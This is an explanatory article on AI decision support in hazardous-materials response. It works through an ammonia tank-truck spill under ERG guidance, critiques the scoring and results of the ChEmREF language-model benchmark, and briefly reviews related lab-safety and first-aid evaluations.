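# Human-in-the-loop AI assistance in chemical emergencies and other safety-critical work

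## What happens in a chemical emergency, and where could an AI assistant help?

In human-in-the-loop AI assistance, an AI system proposes an answer or an action, and a person must accept it before it takes effect. Researchers and companies propose such systems for work where a mistake can kill: emergency calls, medicine, industrial control rooms, and hazardous materials ("hazmat") response. Hazardous materials are substances that endanger health, property or the environment when they escape. Most of the recent proposals involve language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language.

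The first people to arrive at a chemical emergency are mostly firefighters and police officers, and few of them are chemists. Nearly everything they do in the first 15 minutes depends on identifying what is in the container. In North America, their standard manual is PHMSA's *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), or ERG. PHMSA, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, is part of the US Department of Transportation, which writes the book with its Canadian and Mexican counterparts and with help from an Argentine chemical information centre. PHMSA aims to put a copy in every public emergency vehicle in the United States and, according to its *Emergency Response Guidebook (ERG)* web page, has given away more than 18 million copies.

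### A tank truck on its side

Suppose a tank truck of anhydrous ammonia overturns at the edge of a town at ten at night, with hardly any wind. Anhydrous ammonia is ammonia without water, a gas shipped as a liquid under its own pressure. Farmers use it as fertilizer, and cold stores as a refrigerant. It burns eyes, skin and lungs immediately. The gas is lighter than air, but vapour from a leak stays near the ground at first, according to *Ammonia, Anhydrous*, a datasheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

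A passing driver phones the emergency number about a sharp smell and a man coughing beside a truck, but nobody has mentioned ammonia yet. The call-taker gets the location, asks what the caller can see, sends crews and tells the caller to stay away from the cloud. The call-taker can also usefully ask about the container type, visible numbers, injuries, weather and nearby schools or hospitals, because responders will need these details later when they phone for technical help.

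The first crew stops well short of the truck. PHMSA's first instruction is not to rush in, and to approach from upwind, uphill or upstream, with binoculars if available. The crew is looking for a UN number, a four-digit code that identifies a dangerous substance, or a group of them, in transport. Here the number is 1005, shown on the diamond-shaped placard or on an orange panel beside it. The shipping papers also give the number and the proper name, but they are in the cab, which may be inside the cloud.

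Without the UN/NA number, it quickly becomes harder to tell what the hazard is. NOAA's *UN/NA 1005* classes the same ammonia as a non-flammable gas with an inhalation warning for transport inside the United States, and as a poison gas for international transport. A witness who remembers only a "non-flammable gas" sign may report it accurately but leave out the inhalation hazard, which matters most.

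A UN number does not always identify a single chemical. UN 1076 covers both phosgene and diphosgene, and diphosgene evaporates far less readily. Some numbers indicate only a type of hazard. Chemistry World's *Meet the experts who prepare emergency responders for the worst case scenario* describes a December 2024 training exercise on England's Humber Bridge in which the organisers gave crews a generic number for an unspecified corrosive. The crews had to contact the transport company or manufacturer to learn what it was. Field chemistry tests can narrow an unknown substance down to a UN hazard class, but they do not identify it.

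### From the number to the distance

The crew looks up 1005 in the ERG's yellow pages, which list materials by number, and finds Guide 125. The blue pages list the same materials by name. The orange pages contain the 62 guides, each for a group of materials with similar chemistry and toxicity, so Guide 125 also applies to other toxic or corrosive gases. Every guide covers hazards, public safety (including protective clothing and evacuation), fire, spills and first aid. Green highlighting on the ammonia entry means that the gas is toxic to inhale and that the crew must also use the distance tables in the green pages.

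A crew with only a placard can match it against a placard chart. If the crew knows nothing about the material, it uses Guide 111. PHMSA instructs crews to abandon the lookup flowchart and phone for help if more than one dangerous material is involved.

Guide 125 also gives a distance, 100 metres (330 feet) in all directions, as an immediate precaution. It is easy to use this figure by mistake instead of the tables, which are more specific and give larger distances for a leaking tank truck. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025), a test of language models on hazmat questions, gives 330 feet as its example of a safe evacuation distance for an ammonia leak. For the overturned truck, that is 50 metres less than the isolation distance, and it leaves out the downwind zone.

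These are the current ERG figures for large ammonia spills (more than 208 litres). Low wind is below 10 km/h and high wind is above 20 km/h.

| Container | Isolate in all directions | Protect downwind: day, low wind | Day, high wind | Night, low wind | Night, high wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rail tank car | 300 m | 1.6 km | 1.0 km | 4.1 km | 1.3 km |
| Highway tank truck | 150 m | 0.8 km | 0.4 km | 1.8 km | 0.6 km |
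| Farm nurse tank | 60 m | 0.5 km | 0.3 km | 1.4 km | 0.3 km |
| Several small cylinders | 30 m | 0.3 km | 0.1 km | 0.7 km | 0.2 km |

For a small spill the crew isolates 30 metres and protects people 0.1 km downwind by day or 0.2 km by night.

The isolation distance is the radius of a circle that only properly protected responders may enter. The downwind distance is the side of a square in which people should leave or take shelter. For the truck, the square covers about 3.2 square kilometres on a still night, twenty times the 0.16 it covers on a windy afternoon. The question "how far back for ammonia?" therefore has no single answer without the container, the time of day and the wind.

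Gas can also reach hazardous concentrations beyond the printed distances. *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* (2025) describes how Argonne National Laboratory simulated up to a million accidents for each material, varying the amount released, the place, the time and the weather. For each accident, the laboratory calculated the greatest downwind distance at which the gas exceeds a health threshold. The printed figure is the 90th percentile of these distances, so the gas exceeds the threshold further away in one simulated accident in ten. In the analysis for the previous edition, the median distance for small ammonia spills at night was about 30 metres, the 90th percentile about 145 metres and the 99th about 390. Argonne chose not to print the 99th percentile because it judged that this would cause extreme overreaction to most incidents.

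Distances should be longer when a valley channels the cloud, snow covers the ground, the temperature is above 30°C, or a tank empties all at once. In the last case, PHMSA advises doubling the distances if no better information is available. It gives no exact rule for most other adjustments and reserves them for technically qualified people.

Someone then has to choose between evacuation and shelter. PHMSA's criteria favour evacuation when vapour keeps coming and stays near the ground, and shelter when vapour will rise quickly or when people would walk into the gas on their way out. The choice is difficult with ammonia because it stays near the ground at first and rises later. At ten at night most people are already indoors, which favours shelter with windows shut and ventilation off, but this may not protect people in drafty buildings close to the truck.

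The other early decision is what to wear. Work uniforms offer almost no protection against chemicals, and firefighters' ordinary gear offers only limited protection. The crew needs breathing apparatus with its own air supply, and anyone who works near the leak needs a suit that resists ammonia. In the manufacturer's tests listed in NOAA's datasheet, ammonia gas gets through some suit fabrics within ten minutes and others only after more than eight hours. A hurried reader could also miss a prohibition in LANUK's *Guide 125*, a German state agency's copy of the ERG page, which permits water spray to knock down or divert the vapour but forbids aiming water at the spill or the source of the leak.

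### Who decides and who advises

The incident commander has authority over the whole response at the scene and makes the decisions. At first, the commander may be the officer on the first engine. If firefighters want to make a quick rescue in ordinary gear and breathing apparatus, the commander weighs the benefit against the risk to the crew, and has legal duties in doing so. Command normally stays local even when an incident grows. FEMA's *Planning and Decision Framework for Chemical Incident Consequence Management* (2022) describes outside expertise as a supplement to management at the lowest possible level of government.

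Everyone else supplies something the commander lacks. Hazmat technicians have the training and suits to approach the leak and stop it. A hazmat research officer gathers information about the chemical, traditionally following a "rule of threes" that calls for checking at least three references because they sometimes conflict. Fire Engineering's *Hazmat Response and Artificial Intelligence*, by veteran responders Rick Edinger and Gregory Noll, traces this practice to the years when the officer worked with several books open at once.

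Chemists usually advise by phone. In Britain the fire service's hazmat adviser can call the National Chemical Emergency Centre at any hour. In Canada the equivalent is CANUTEC, the national transport emergency centre. During an incident, CANUTEC staff can send a crew the material's properties and incompatibilities, and the evacuation distances (Transport Canada, 2021). They also coordinate communication with the shipper and with medical specialists (Transport Canada, *CANUTEC*).

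Poison centres advise the people who treat the casualties. Hospitals expecting patients from the ammonia truck could use Minnesota Poison Control System's *Irritant Gases Fact Sheet* (2026), which states that someone exposed only to the gas poses no contamination risk to others, but that clothing soaked in ammonia solution may burn a rescuer.

### The software they already have

Much of this is already available on a phone. The ERG is a free app. CAMEO Chemicals, a database from NOAA and the US Environmental Protection Agency, shows the ERG entry alongside exposure limits, reactivity warnings and protective suit data. Other programs in the CAMEO suite map a release and model its plume. CHEMM (Chemical Hazards Emergency Medical Management), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, covers medical care and includes a tool that suggests a likely type of poisoning from a patient's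 symptoms.

These tools are good at exact recall from a known edition, which matters because the guidance changes between editions. Transport Canada's *Summary of changes from ERG2020 to ERG2024* records 19 materials that moved to a different guide and revisions to both sets of distances. The *Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* in the 2000 edition gave one night-time figure for any large ammonia spill, 0.7 miles. The current figure for a rail tank car on a still night is 2.6 miles. A language model trained on several editions from the web could produce either figure. Another edition is due, and the slides for PHMSA's *2024 ERG HMEP Grants Conference* (2024) invite comments on a 2028 guidebook.

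The databases cannot observe the scene, so the user usually has to identify the substance, pick the right row and notice when the advice does not apply. For example, NOAA's page for UN 1005 (ammonia) cautions that ERG recommendations are not for spills at facilities. But ammonia also leaks in ice rinks and meat plants, and the US National Response Team's *Quick Reference Guide* warns that dangerous concentrations can build up quickly in enclosed spaces. A crew in a basement corridor could follow the road-transport table correctly without noticing that it does not apply to their leak.

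### Where a language model could save time

A language model can take a messy description and return a short answer, which none of these databases does well. At each step of the ammonia incident, it could help but could also make a mistake.

| Step | What a model could speed up | What a wrong answer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency call | Transcribe the call, extract the location and visible markings, prompt for missing details | Send the first crew in from downwind |
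| Identification | Turn a half-read number, a trade name or symptoms into candidate substances | Start every later step from the wrong substance |
| Guide lookup | Find the right guide and shorten it | Drop a prohibition, such as the one on hosing the leak |
| Distances | Combine container, hour and wind and find the row | Too short, people stay in the gas; too long, people leave safe houses and crews spread thin |
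| Clothing | Match the gas to suit data | Put a technician in a suit that ammonia penetrates within minutes |
| Handover | Draft a summary for specialists and hospitals | Pass on an early guess as an established fact |

Identification is probably the step to worry about most. A wrong distance is a single error, but a wrong chemical name leads to the wrong guide, the wrong distance, and possibly the wrong suit and the wrong advice to the hospital, all of which will look consistent with each other.

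It is less clear how much time a model would save. Surana and colleagues estimate that responders may spend a few minutes consulting the ERG or a database to convert a chemical's name into the form they need. They argue that a model could do this faster, but the models they tested made too many errors to work without supervision. Edinger and Noll imagine a system that uses thousands of databases, live weather and local maps to produce objectives for the commander in under a minute. When they asked the early tools about specific incidents, they got only general answers.

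If the crew at the ammonia truck can read the number "1005", an ordinary app returns the exact entry in seconds and a language model adds little. A model can probably help more when the number is missing, the witnesses disagree and the shipping papers are inside the ammonia cloud. But in those cases the commander also has the least information to check its answer against.

Firehouse's *2024 Emergency Response Guidebook* points out that finding one's way around the ERG takes practice and that most agencies do not handle hazmat incidents regularly. This is an argument for a faster tool, but it also means that many users will have little experience to check the tool's answers against.

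### In the loop, on the loop

Suppose the ammonia crew does have such a system, and it displays "isolate 150 m, protect 1.8 km downwind" with the relevant ERG row, but the commander makes the decision. The system is then providing decision support, which means giving information, alerts or advice to a person who decides.

An AI system could draft a warning to every phone in the downwind square. With a human in the loop, the system sends the message only after the commander approves it. With a human on the loop, the system sends the message itself and extends the warning area as the wind turns, while the commander watches and can stop it.

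In practice, the arrangements differ when the commander is busy with something else. With a human in the loop, no warning goes out, and people may breathe ammonia while they wait for it. If the human is on the loop, the system sends the warning whether or not it is right, and stepping in does little good once several thousand people have read an instruction to leave their houses. One incident can involve all three arrangements, so a useful description of human oversight has to specify which output it covers and what happens if nobody responds.

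As in chemical emergencies, people working in emergency dispatch, medicine and control rooms have little time and incomplete information, and some of their mistakes cannot be undone. A dispatcher has to judge from a caller's voice whether someone's heart has stopped, a doctor may have to treat a patient before the test results arrive, and a plant operator may face a screen of alarms that share one cause. These fields also handle far more cases than chemical response does. Bureau Veritas, a company that advises British emergency services, told Chemistry World that its chemists help with chemical leaks once or twice a month, whereas a busy dispatch centre can compare a machine's judgment with what happened across thousands of calls. The comparison with chemical emergencies is imperfect because the hazards and working conditions differ, but large studies of people working with such machines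 are far easier to run in these fields than at the scene of a spill.

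## How well do language models answer hazmat questions?

The most direct evidence comes from a written test rather than real spills. In November 2025, Surana and colleagues published ChEmREF, the Chemical Emergency Response Evaluation Framework, to find out whether a language model could take over some of the lookup work that crews now do with the ERG. The six models they tested all date from 2024, and newer generations have since replaced them. The test's design is still relevant because anyone who evaluates a current model on hazmat questions has to decide what counts as a right answer, and some of ChEmREF's scoring rules seem to affect the results as much as the choice of model does.

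### What the models had to do

Surana and colleagues matched 1,035 hazardous materials in the 2024 ERG with entries in PubChem, a public chemical database. Two of the three tasks use random samples of 100 chemicals from this list, and the third does not use the list.

Task I is translation. A chemical can go by a name, a number or several kinds of technical notation, and the model has to turn one into another. Surana and colleagues use tert-butyl alcohol as their example:

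| Form | Example | ChEmREF's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common name | tert-Butyl alcohol | Unstructured |
| Synonym | Trimethylcarbinol | Unstructured |
| UN number | 1120 | Unstructured |
| IUPAC name (built by international naming rules) | 2-methylpropan-2-ol | Structured |
| Molecular formula (a count of the atoms) | C4H10O | Structured |
| SMILES (the molecule's structure as a line of text) | CC(C)(C)O | Structured |
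| InChI (a longer standard code for the structure) | InChI=1S/C4H10O/c1-4(2,3)5/h5H,1-3H3 | Structured |

Twelve types of question require converting one of the four structured forms into another. The "unstructured" setting adds seven more. Six of these convert between the common name and the UN number, IUPAC name or formula, three in each direction, and the seventh converts a synonym to the common name. An answer is scored as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly.

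Each prompt in Task II describes an incident, such as a fire involving mercuric nitrate, and requests recommendations under one of six ERG headings: fire or explosion, health, public safety, protective clothing, spills, and first aid. Combining 100 chemicals, four structured forms of each and six headings gives 2,400 questions. Another language model compares each answer with the ERG's text and marks it incorrect (0), partially correct (0.5) or correct (1). This judge was GPT-4-Turbo according to the main text, but according to the appendix it was GPT-4o, which was also one of the six models tested.

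Task III consists of 865 multiple-choice questions from 46 quizzes on ProProfs, a public quiz site. The repository where Surana and colleagues released their data lists "617+" questions, so a rerun might not use exactly the same ones.

All the models answered from memory, so Task II tested their recall of a book that most crews carry. A firefighter could get every answer right by looking it up in the free app.

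### The scores

All columns show percentages except the last, where a lower number is better. Llama-3.1, Phi-4 and Phi-3 are general-purpose models that anyone can download, and GPT-4o is one that OpenAI runs. ChemLLM has extra training in chemistry and Med42 in medicine. The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Structured translation | Unstructured translation | Response advice | Exam questions | Error in quantities |
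| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.4 | 68.0 | 52.7 | 63.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1 (70) | 93.1 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.0 | 5.1 |
| Med42 (70) | 88.7 | 61.9 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 (14) | 97.2 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 60.0 | 2.8 |
| ChemLLM (7) | 79.9 | 56.8 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 120.0 |
| Phi-3 (3.8) | 93.7 | 60.0 | 42.7 | 49.0 | 3.8 |

GPT-4o's score of 52.7% for response advice could come from answers that were each about half right or from a mix of perfect and wrong answers. A commander would have to treat these two cases very differently. Surana and colleagues describe answers that get the outline right but leave out details. A model might, for example, recommend protective equipment without mentioning gloves or eye protection.

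Extra training in chemistry did not help much. ChemLLM's developers trained it on seven million chemistry questions and answers, yet it came last in structured translation and last on the exam. It failed about one time in seven even when it only had to repeat an identifier in the same form. Surana and colleagues suspect that specialised training makes a model lose some of its general knowledge. This is plausible, but they did not test the general model that ChemLLM's developers started from, so they cannot separate the effect of the training from the weaknesses of a small model. Size alone does not explain the results, because Phi-3 is about half as big and beat ChemLLM on everything except response advice.

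On the exam, the models did best on workplace safety and hazard communication (75.6% on average) and worst on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics (46.5%, from only three quizzes). They averaged 51.9% on the 15 quizzes about hazmat awareness and operations, probably the category closest to what the first crew on scene needs to know. Other questions have little to do with emergencies, such as how often a truck driver must check the tyres or what quantity of chlorine requires a driver to stop before a railway crossing.

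Since the quizzes are public, the answers could have been in a model's training data. Surana and colleagues searched several open collections of training text for exact copies of the questions and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search would miss reworded copies, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data.

### How much of the "communication gap" is failed lookup?

Surana and colleagues report average scores of 91.7% for structured translation and 60.5% for unstructured translation. (The six structured scores in their results average 90.8%, but the difference is too small to matter.) They conclude that models handle technical notation well but do poorly with the forms people use when they talk, which they call a "human-AI communication gap". If a model's score really drops 30 points whenever people talk normally, that is a serious problem for a crew that works by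 radio.

However, the two settings also used different prompts. For structured translation, the prompt included a worked example and the model reasoned step by step. For unstructured translation, the prompt contained only the question, because Surana and colleagues had found that examples and reasoning did not consistently improve answers to the unstructured questions. In their pilot tests, changing the prompt shifted ChemLLM's score by up to 14 points and Phi-4's by almost nothing, so the prompts probably explain at most part of the gap. The distinction between the settings is also slight. The appendix illustrates both with the same question, the molecular formula of sodium superoxide, and the two samples differ only in the step-by-step reasoning.

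The label "unstructured" is also odd for UN numbers, which are official four-digit codes rather than colloquial names. They are hard for a language model because they are arbitrary. Nothing about the digits 1120 suggests an alcohol, so a model without the list must have memorised the pairing. Surana and colleagues found that most of the models struggled to identify UN numbers and were worse at converting a common name to a UN number than to a formula or IUPAC name.

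Two of the seven unstructured translations involve UN numbers. If the models had failed every question on those two, the other five would have averaged about 85%, and the gap to structured translation would shrink from 30 points to about 6. The models presumably got some UN numbers right, so lookup accounts for less of the gap than that, but it could still account for a large part.

Only one of the seven starts from an alternative name for a chemical, which is the closest ChEmREF comes to everyday or trade language. The models did comparatively well on it. Surana and colleagues treat the high scores on synonyms as a reason for responders to use such models, which is hard to reconcile with their broader conclusion.

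Exact matching adds another difficulty, because many chemicals have several correct names. The ERG's number index lists 1789 as both hydrochloric acid and muriatic acid, and 1845 as both solid carbon dioxide and dry ice. CAMEO Chemicals' *Chemical Datasheet* for ethanol lists more than 40 names, including grain alcohol, spirits of wine and several brands. If the answer key has one name and the model gives another, the model scores zero, even though a crew could find the right page with either. This is less of a problem for technical notation, because PubChem publishes one preferred SMILES string for each compound and ChEmREF uses it as the key.

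All this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Surana and colleagues report that translation from a common name into the other forms was only about half as accurate as translation between structured forms, which implies roughly 45%. Even if the models got every UN number wrong, their accuracy on formulas and IUPAC names would be about 68%, still more than 20 points below the average for structured forms. The different prompts and weaker recall of the names may each explain part of the remaining gap.

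Surana and colleagues suggest that models do well on structured forms because these follow rules that a model can apply step by step. Their comparison with other chemicals indicates that memory may also play a part. Average accuracy in structured translation was 90.9% for hazardous materials but 77.7% for 100 non-hazardous compounds, although the same naming rules apply to both. The non-hazardous compounds may have more complicated molecules, but the models' familiarity with common industrial chemicals is at least as likely an explanation.

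The models scored highest on translations such as turning a SMILES string into an InChI code, which a crew has no reason to do at a spill because the ERG lists materials by UN number and by name. They did badly with UN numbers, for which an ordinary app already gives the exact entry. None of the translation questions resembles the call in the ammonia example, where the driver reports a sharp smell and a man coughing, so evidence about everyday speech has to come from elsewhere.

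### One formula, two guides

A molecular formula looks precise but gives only the number of atoms of each kind. It does not show how they are connected. Surana and colleagues introduce the translation task with the example of converting C2H6O to "ethanol". Dimethyl ether, which CAMEO Chemicals writes as CH3OCH3, also has two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Ethanol is a liquid. Dimethyl ether is a gas that companies ship as a liquid under pressure, and a container may rupture violently in a long fire. They need different ERG guides, as the ethanol datasheet and the one from CAMEO Chemicals for dimethyl ether show:

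| | Ethanol | Dimethyl ether |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERG guide | 127 | 115 |
| Isolate at once, in all directions | 50 m | 100 m |
| Large spill: consider evacuating downwind | 300 m | 800 m |
| Tank on fire: isolate in all directions | 800 m | 1,600 m |
| Putting out a fire | Use alcohol-resistant foam; flames may be invisible | Leave a leaking gas fire burning unless someone can stop the leak |

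ChEmREF would mark "ethanol" as correct even when the chemical is dimethyl ether. A crew that followed the ethanol guide at a dimethyl ether leak would use at most half the correct isolation distance, and might put out a flame while gas keeps escaping.

The same thing happens in another published sample question, which asks for the SMILES form of C4H10O and gives tert-butyl alcohol as the answer. Four alcohols and three ethers, including diethyl ether, have that formula. A careful chemist would score zero for replying that the question has no single answer.

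Yet the models usually gave the answer in the key. Three of the twelve structured translations start from a formula. Phi-4 got 97.2% over all twelve, so it must have matched the key at least about 89% of the time on those three. Perhaps most of the 100 chemicals have simple formulas that fit only one realistic candidate, as many salts do. When a formula fits several, the model has to guess the most familiar one. That works well on the test, but in an emergency the responder wouldn't be told that the formula fits other chemicals too. A useful assistant would name the alternatives or ask whether the leak is a liquid or a gas.

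UN numbers can be ambiguous too, though the consequences are milder in this case. ChEmREF's answer key pairs UN 1120 with tert-butyl alcohol, but the official transport name is "butanols", according to *Butanols, isomers or isomeric mixture*, a page from Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM). A model that answers "butanols" would be marked wrong in ChEmREF, although the answer is correct under the transport rules. It should also lead a crew to Guide 129, which CAMEO Chemicals gives for tert-butyl alcohol, because the ERG assigns guides by UN number. Exact matching therefore rejects a harmless answer here, even though it accepts "ethanol" for C2H6O, which could be dangerous.

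SMILES can represent only chemicals with a definite molecular structure, and many ERG entries don't have one. UN 1760, for instance, covers chemical kits, corrosive cleaning liquids, liquid weed killers and ferrous chloride solution, and UN 1856 is oily rags. Entries like these could hardly appear in Task I, although a crew may well encounter them on the road.

### Missing numbers and the "cautiousness" score

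Much of the advice in Task II depends on a quantity, such as a distance or a time. When the ERG's answer included a number, the models gave a number of the right kind (a length for a length, for example) in only 20% of cases. This is perhaps the most worrying result in ChEmREF, because an instruction like "evacuate the area" can seem complete even though it doesn't give a distance.

For the answers that did include a suitable number, Surana and colleagues calculated an error that they call "cautiousness". They take the difference between the model's figure and the ERG's, ignore whether it is too high or too low, divide by the ERG's figure, and average over all such answers:

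error = |correct value − model's value| ÷ correct value

If the correct distance is 330 feet, some possible answers score as follows:

| Model's answer | Error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 feet | 1.0 |
| 33 feet | 0.9 |
| 165 feet | 0.5 |
| 330 feet | 0 |
| 660 feet | 1.0 |
| 3,300 feet | 9.0 |

If the correct distance is 330 feet, answers of 33 and 3,300 feet are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the first has an error of 0.9 and the second an error of 9. Evacuating too many people has its own dangers, but it isn't ten times worse than leaving people in the gas beside the leak. The error can't exceed 1 when a distance is too short, but it has no limit when the distance is too long. A model that recommended zero feet for every chemical would have an average error of 1.0, lower than that of any of the six models tested, of which GPT-4o was the best at 2.0.

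ChemLLM had an average error of 120. Surana and colleagues inspected its answers, saw that it tended to overestimate, and described it as the most cautious of the models. But a few absurd figures may account for this average, and it doesn't show how many of the other answers were too short. It would be more useful to report the share of distances that were too short, and by how much, separately from the share that were too long. If a single number is necessary, a ratio would at least treat 33 and 3,300 as equally far from a correct distance of 330.

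The correct value is doubtful for some gases. The six headings of Task II match the ERG's orange guides, not its more specific green tables. If the answer key uses the orange guide's 100 metres for ammonia, a model that correctly answered 150 metres for a leaking tank truck would have an error of 0.5. The sample scenarios also don't specify the container, the time of day or the wind.

Surana and colleagues also complain that the answers were too long. They read 20 of GPT-4o's recommendations and found that it often went beyond the question. In their example, they describe the prompt as a question about the fire and explosion hazards of sodium superoxide, and the model added an evacuation distance and advice on protective equipment. The prompt may be partly to blame, because the published sample for the fire heading explicitly includes a request for "necessary evacuation procedures", and GPT-4o's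 answer has a section with almost that title. More importantly, despite its length, the answer included neither the warning that containers may explode when heated nor the warning that runoff may start another fire, and the judge marked it partially correct.

### One responder checks the judge

Since a language model graded the advice, Surana and colleagues had a co-author grade some of it too. The co-author was an emergency medical technician with hazmat training and five years of experience in the field. This person graded answers from GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Phi-4, which the team chose as two of the best models and the worst one.

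The reported sample is 96 answers. This was probably 96 for each of the three models, or 288 in total, because the percentages only work out that way. For example, an agreement rate of 88.5% is 85 out of 96. If the 96 answers were split evenly among the models, each would have 32, and no whole number out of 32 gives 88.5%.

| Model | Judge's score in the main results | Judge's score in the check | Responder's score in the check | Same mark from both |
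| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7 | 69.8 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| Phi-4 | 25.2 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |

Surana and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge agrees with a human expert. It roughly does on average, but a crew uses one answer at a time. The judge and the responder disagreed about 23 of GPT-4o's 96 answers, yet their average scores were almost the same because the judge scored answers too high about as often as too low.

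The automatic judge and the responder disagreed about only 11 of Llama-3.1's 96 answers, but the responder's total was 7.5 marks lower. Eleven half-mark differences would add up to only 5.5. If both used the same three possible marks, the judge must have marked at least four answers fully correct that the responder marked fully wrong. Four in 96 is not many, but an automatic judge that passes such answers cannot be the last check before a crew uses them.

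The main results and the check also contradict each other. Phi-4 ranks last in the main results with 25.2% but first in the check with about 85%, even though the same kind of judge produced both figures. The other two models also score higher in the check, by 17 and 19 points, so the sample may have contained easier questions. Easier questions could hardly explain Phi-4's 61-point rise, and Surana and colleagues offer no explanation.

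The low figure for Phi-4 may be the wrong one. Phi-4 had the second-smallest error in quantities. It also scored 79.9 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer resembles the ERG's text in meaning and wording. The highest score was Med42's 80.5. A model that gave bad advice three times out of four would be unlikely to do so well on both measures. Perhaps something went wrong when the researchers collected or graded Phi-4's answers for the main results, but checking this would require the raw files.

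Surana and colleagues average five of the scores and put GPT-4o well ahead of Phi-4, by 71.4 to 62.2. With the judge's scores from the check, the averages are nearly equal, at 74.8 and 74.5. A fire service that wanted a small model to run offline on its own computer would draw opposite conclusions about Phi-4 from the two sets of figures.

The check is also limited because it relies on one person who helped design the study, and no second responder graded the same answers. Surana and colleagues recognise that they need human checks on a much larger scale.

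### Newer tests of chemical safety and first aid

Other researchers have tested models on safety in laboratories, where the chemicals are often the same as in a spill but people usually know what they are. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) has 765 multiple-choice questions, which follow US workplace safety rules, and 404 realistic scenarios with hidden hazards. All 19 models in its published results made mistakes. In complex scenarios, they put the wrong risks first and invented facts. Additional training on the subject improved the smaller models substantially, while more elaborate methods did little. This may be consistent with ChemLLM's poor results, since training on safety questions is much closer to the test than training on chemistry in general. The benchmark's journal version came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, according to the references in *ChemTriage* (2026), a paper about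 using language models to review chemical synthesis plans before anyone carries them out.

*LABSHIELD* (March 2026) evaluates 33 models that can interpret images as well as text, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All of them did worse than human experts. In the most dangerous scenarios, the models consistently underestimated severe hazards. Models built to control robots were no safer than general ones. Models that reasoned before they answered did only somewhat better.

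Models with good multiple-choice scores in LABSHIELD did not reliably behave safely. This is a reason for caution about ChEmREF's exam, where newer models may well score far above 63.9%. A multiple-choice question states the problem and includes the right answer among the options. In LABSHIELD, the models that were good at noticing hazards had much better safety results, and a crew at a spill also has to notice the hazard before asking about it.

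*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the same generation. The researchers wrote five short cases (drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite) and gave each case to each model three times. One researcher scored the 30 responses from 0 to 2 against American Red Cross guidelines. Both models recognised every emergency and gave correct advice on when to get professional help.

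The first-aid instructions were less reliable. Claude scored 2.0 for accuracy and GPT-4o 1.5. GPT-4o failed to recommend naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, and was vague about taking shelter after a lightning strike. The typical fault was an omission, as in ChEmREF, and a bystander who does not already know about naloxone will not notice that it is missing.

The comparison between the two models is weak, though. West and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft the cases, which may have favoured Claude, although experts connected with the Red Cross reviewed them. They report that Claude was slightly safer, with 2.0 against 1.9, but both models scored the same on every case and the difference comes entirely from rounding. They also told both models to speak as experts in first aid and emergency medicine, which a frightened bystander is unlikely to do, and none of the five cases involves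 a chemical.

### What newer models have overtaken

The figures of 68.0%, 52.7% and 63.9% don't measure what language models can do now. By September 2026, *ChemTriage* was citing GPT-5.6, a much later OpenAI model than GPT-4o. Newer models probably do better on the exams and at translating between technical forms, and they may know more UN numbers. The first-aid results are out of date for the same reason. LABSHIELD is more recent, but it also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

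It is unclear how much better newer models are at hazmat questions. Surana and colleagues' repository lists results for only the original six models, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. A rerun would not be a large job, since each model would answer about 5,200 translation, advice and exam questions, 1,900 of them for the translation task. A current system would normally search for an answer instead of relying on memory, so a rerun should test it both with and without access to the ERG.

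Access would matter most for facts that change. The 2024 edition of the ERG added eleven UN numbers (3550 to 3560), according to Transport Canada, and moved resin solution from Guide 127 to Guide 128. A model whose training ended before these changes cannot have learned them, and it may well give the old guide for resin solution.

Better models will not fix the problems in ChEmREF's questions and scoring. The formula C2H6O fits two substances, and an unspecified ammonia leak has no single correct distance. A newer model might even lose marks for asking which container is leaking. Before anyone compares 2026 models on ChEmREF, the answer key should accept every valid name and allow requests for missing information, and the scoring should count distances that are too short separately.

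## Why do everyday words cause trouble, and what helps?

In the ammonia example, a driver phones about a sharp smell, and some minutes later a commander reads a distance off a screen. Meaning can be lost at four points along the way. The driver may leave out something important, and speech recognition may get the driver's words wrong. The model may match correct words to the wrong substance or category. Finally, the commander may misunderstand a correct reply. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from medicine, police radio and aviation.

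### Callers don't know what matters

The driver mentions the smell and the coughing man because people notice those things. Most people don't know what the number on the orange panel means, so the driver may not mention it even if it is in plain view, and a model can't recover the number unless someone provides it.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people describe a problem to a language model. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly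 internet search or their own knowledge. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

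The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no more often than the control group, and were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition.

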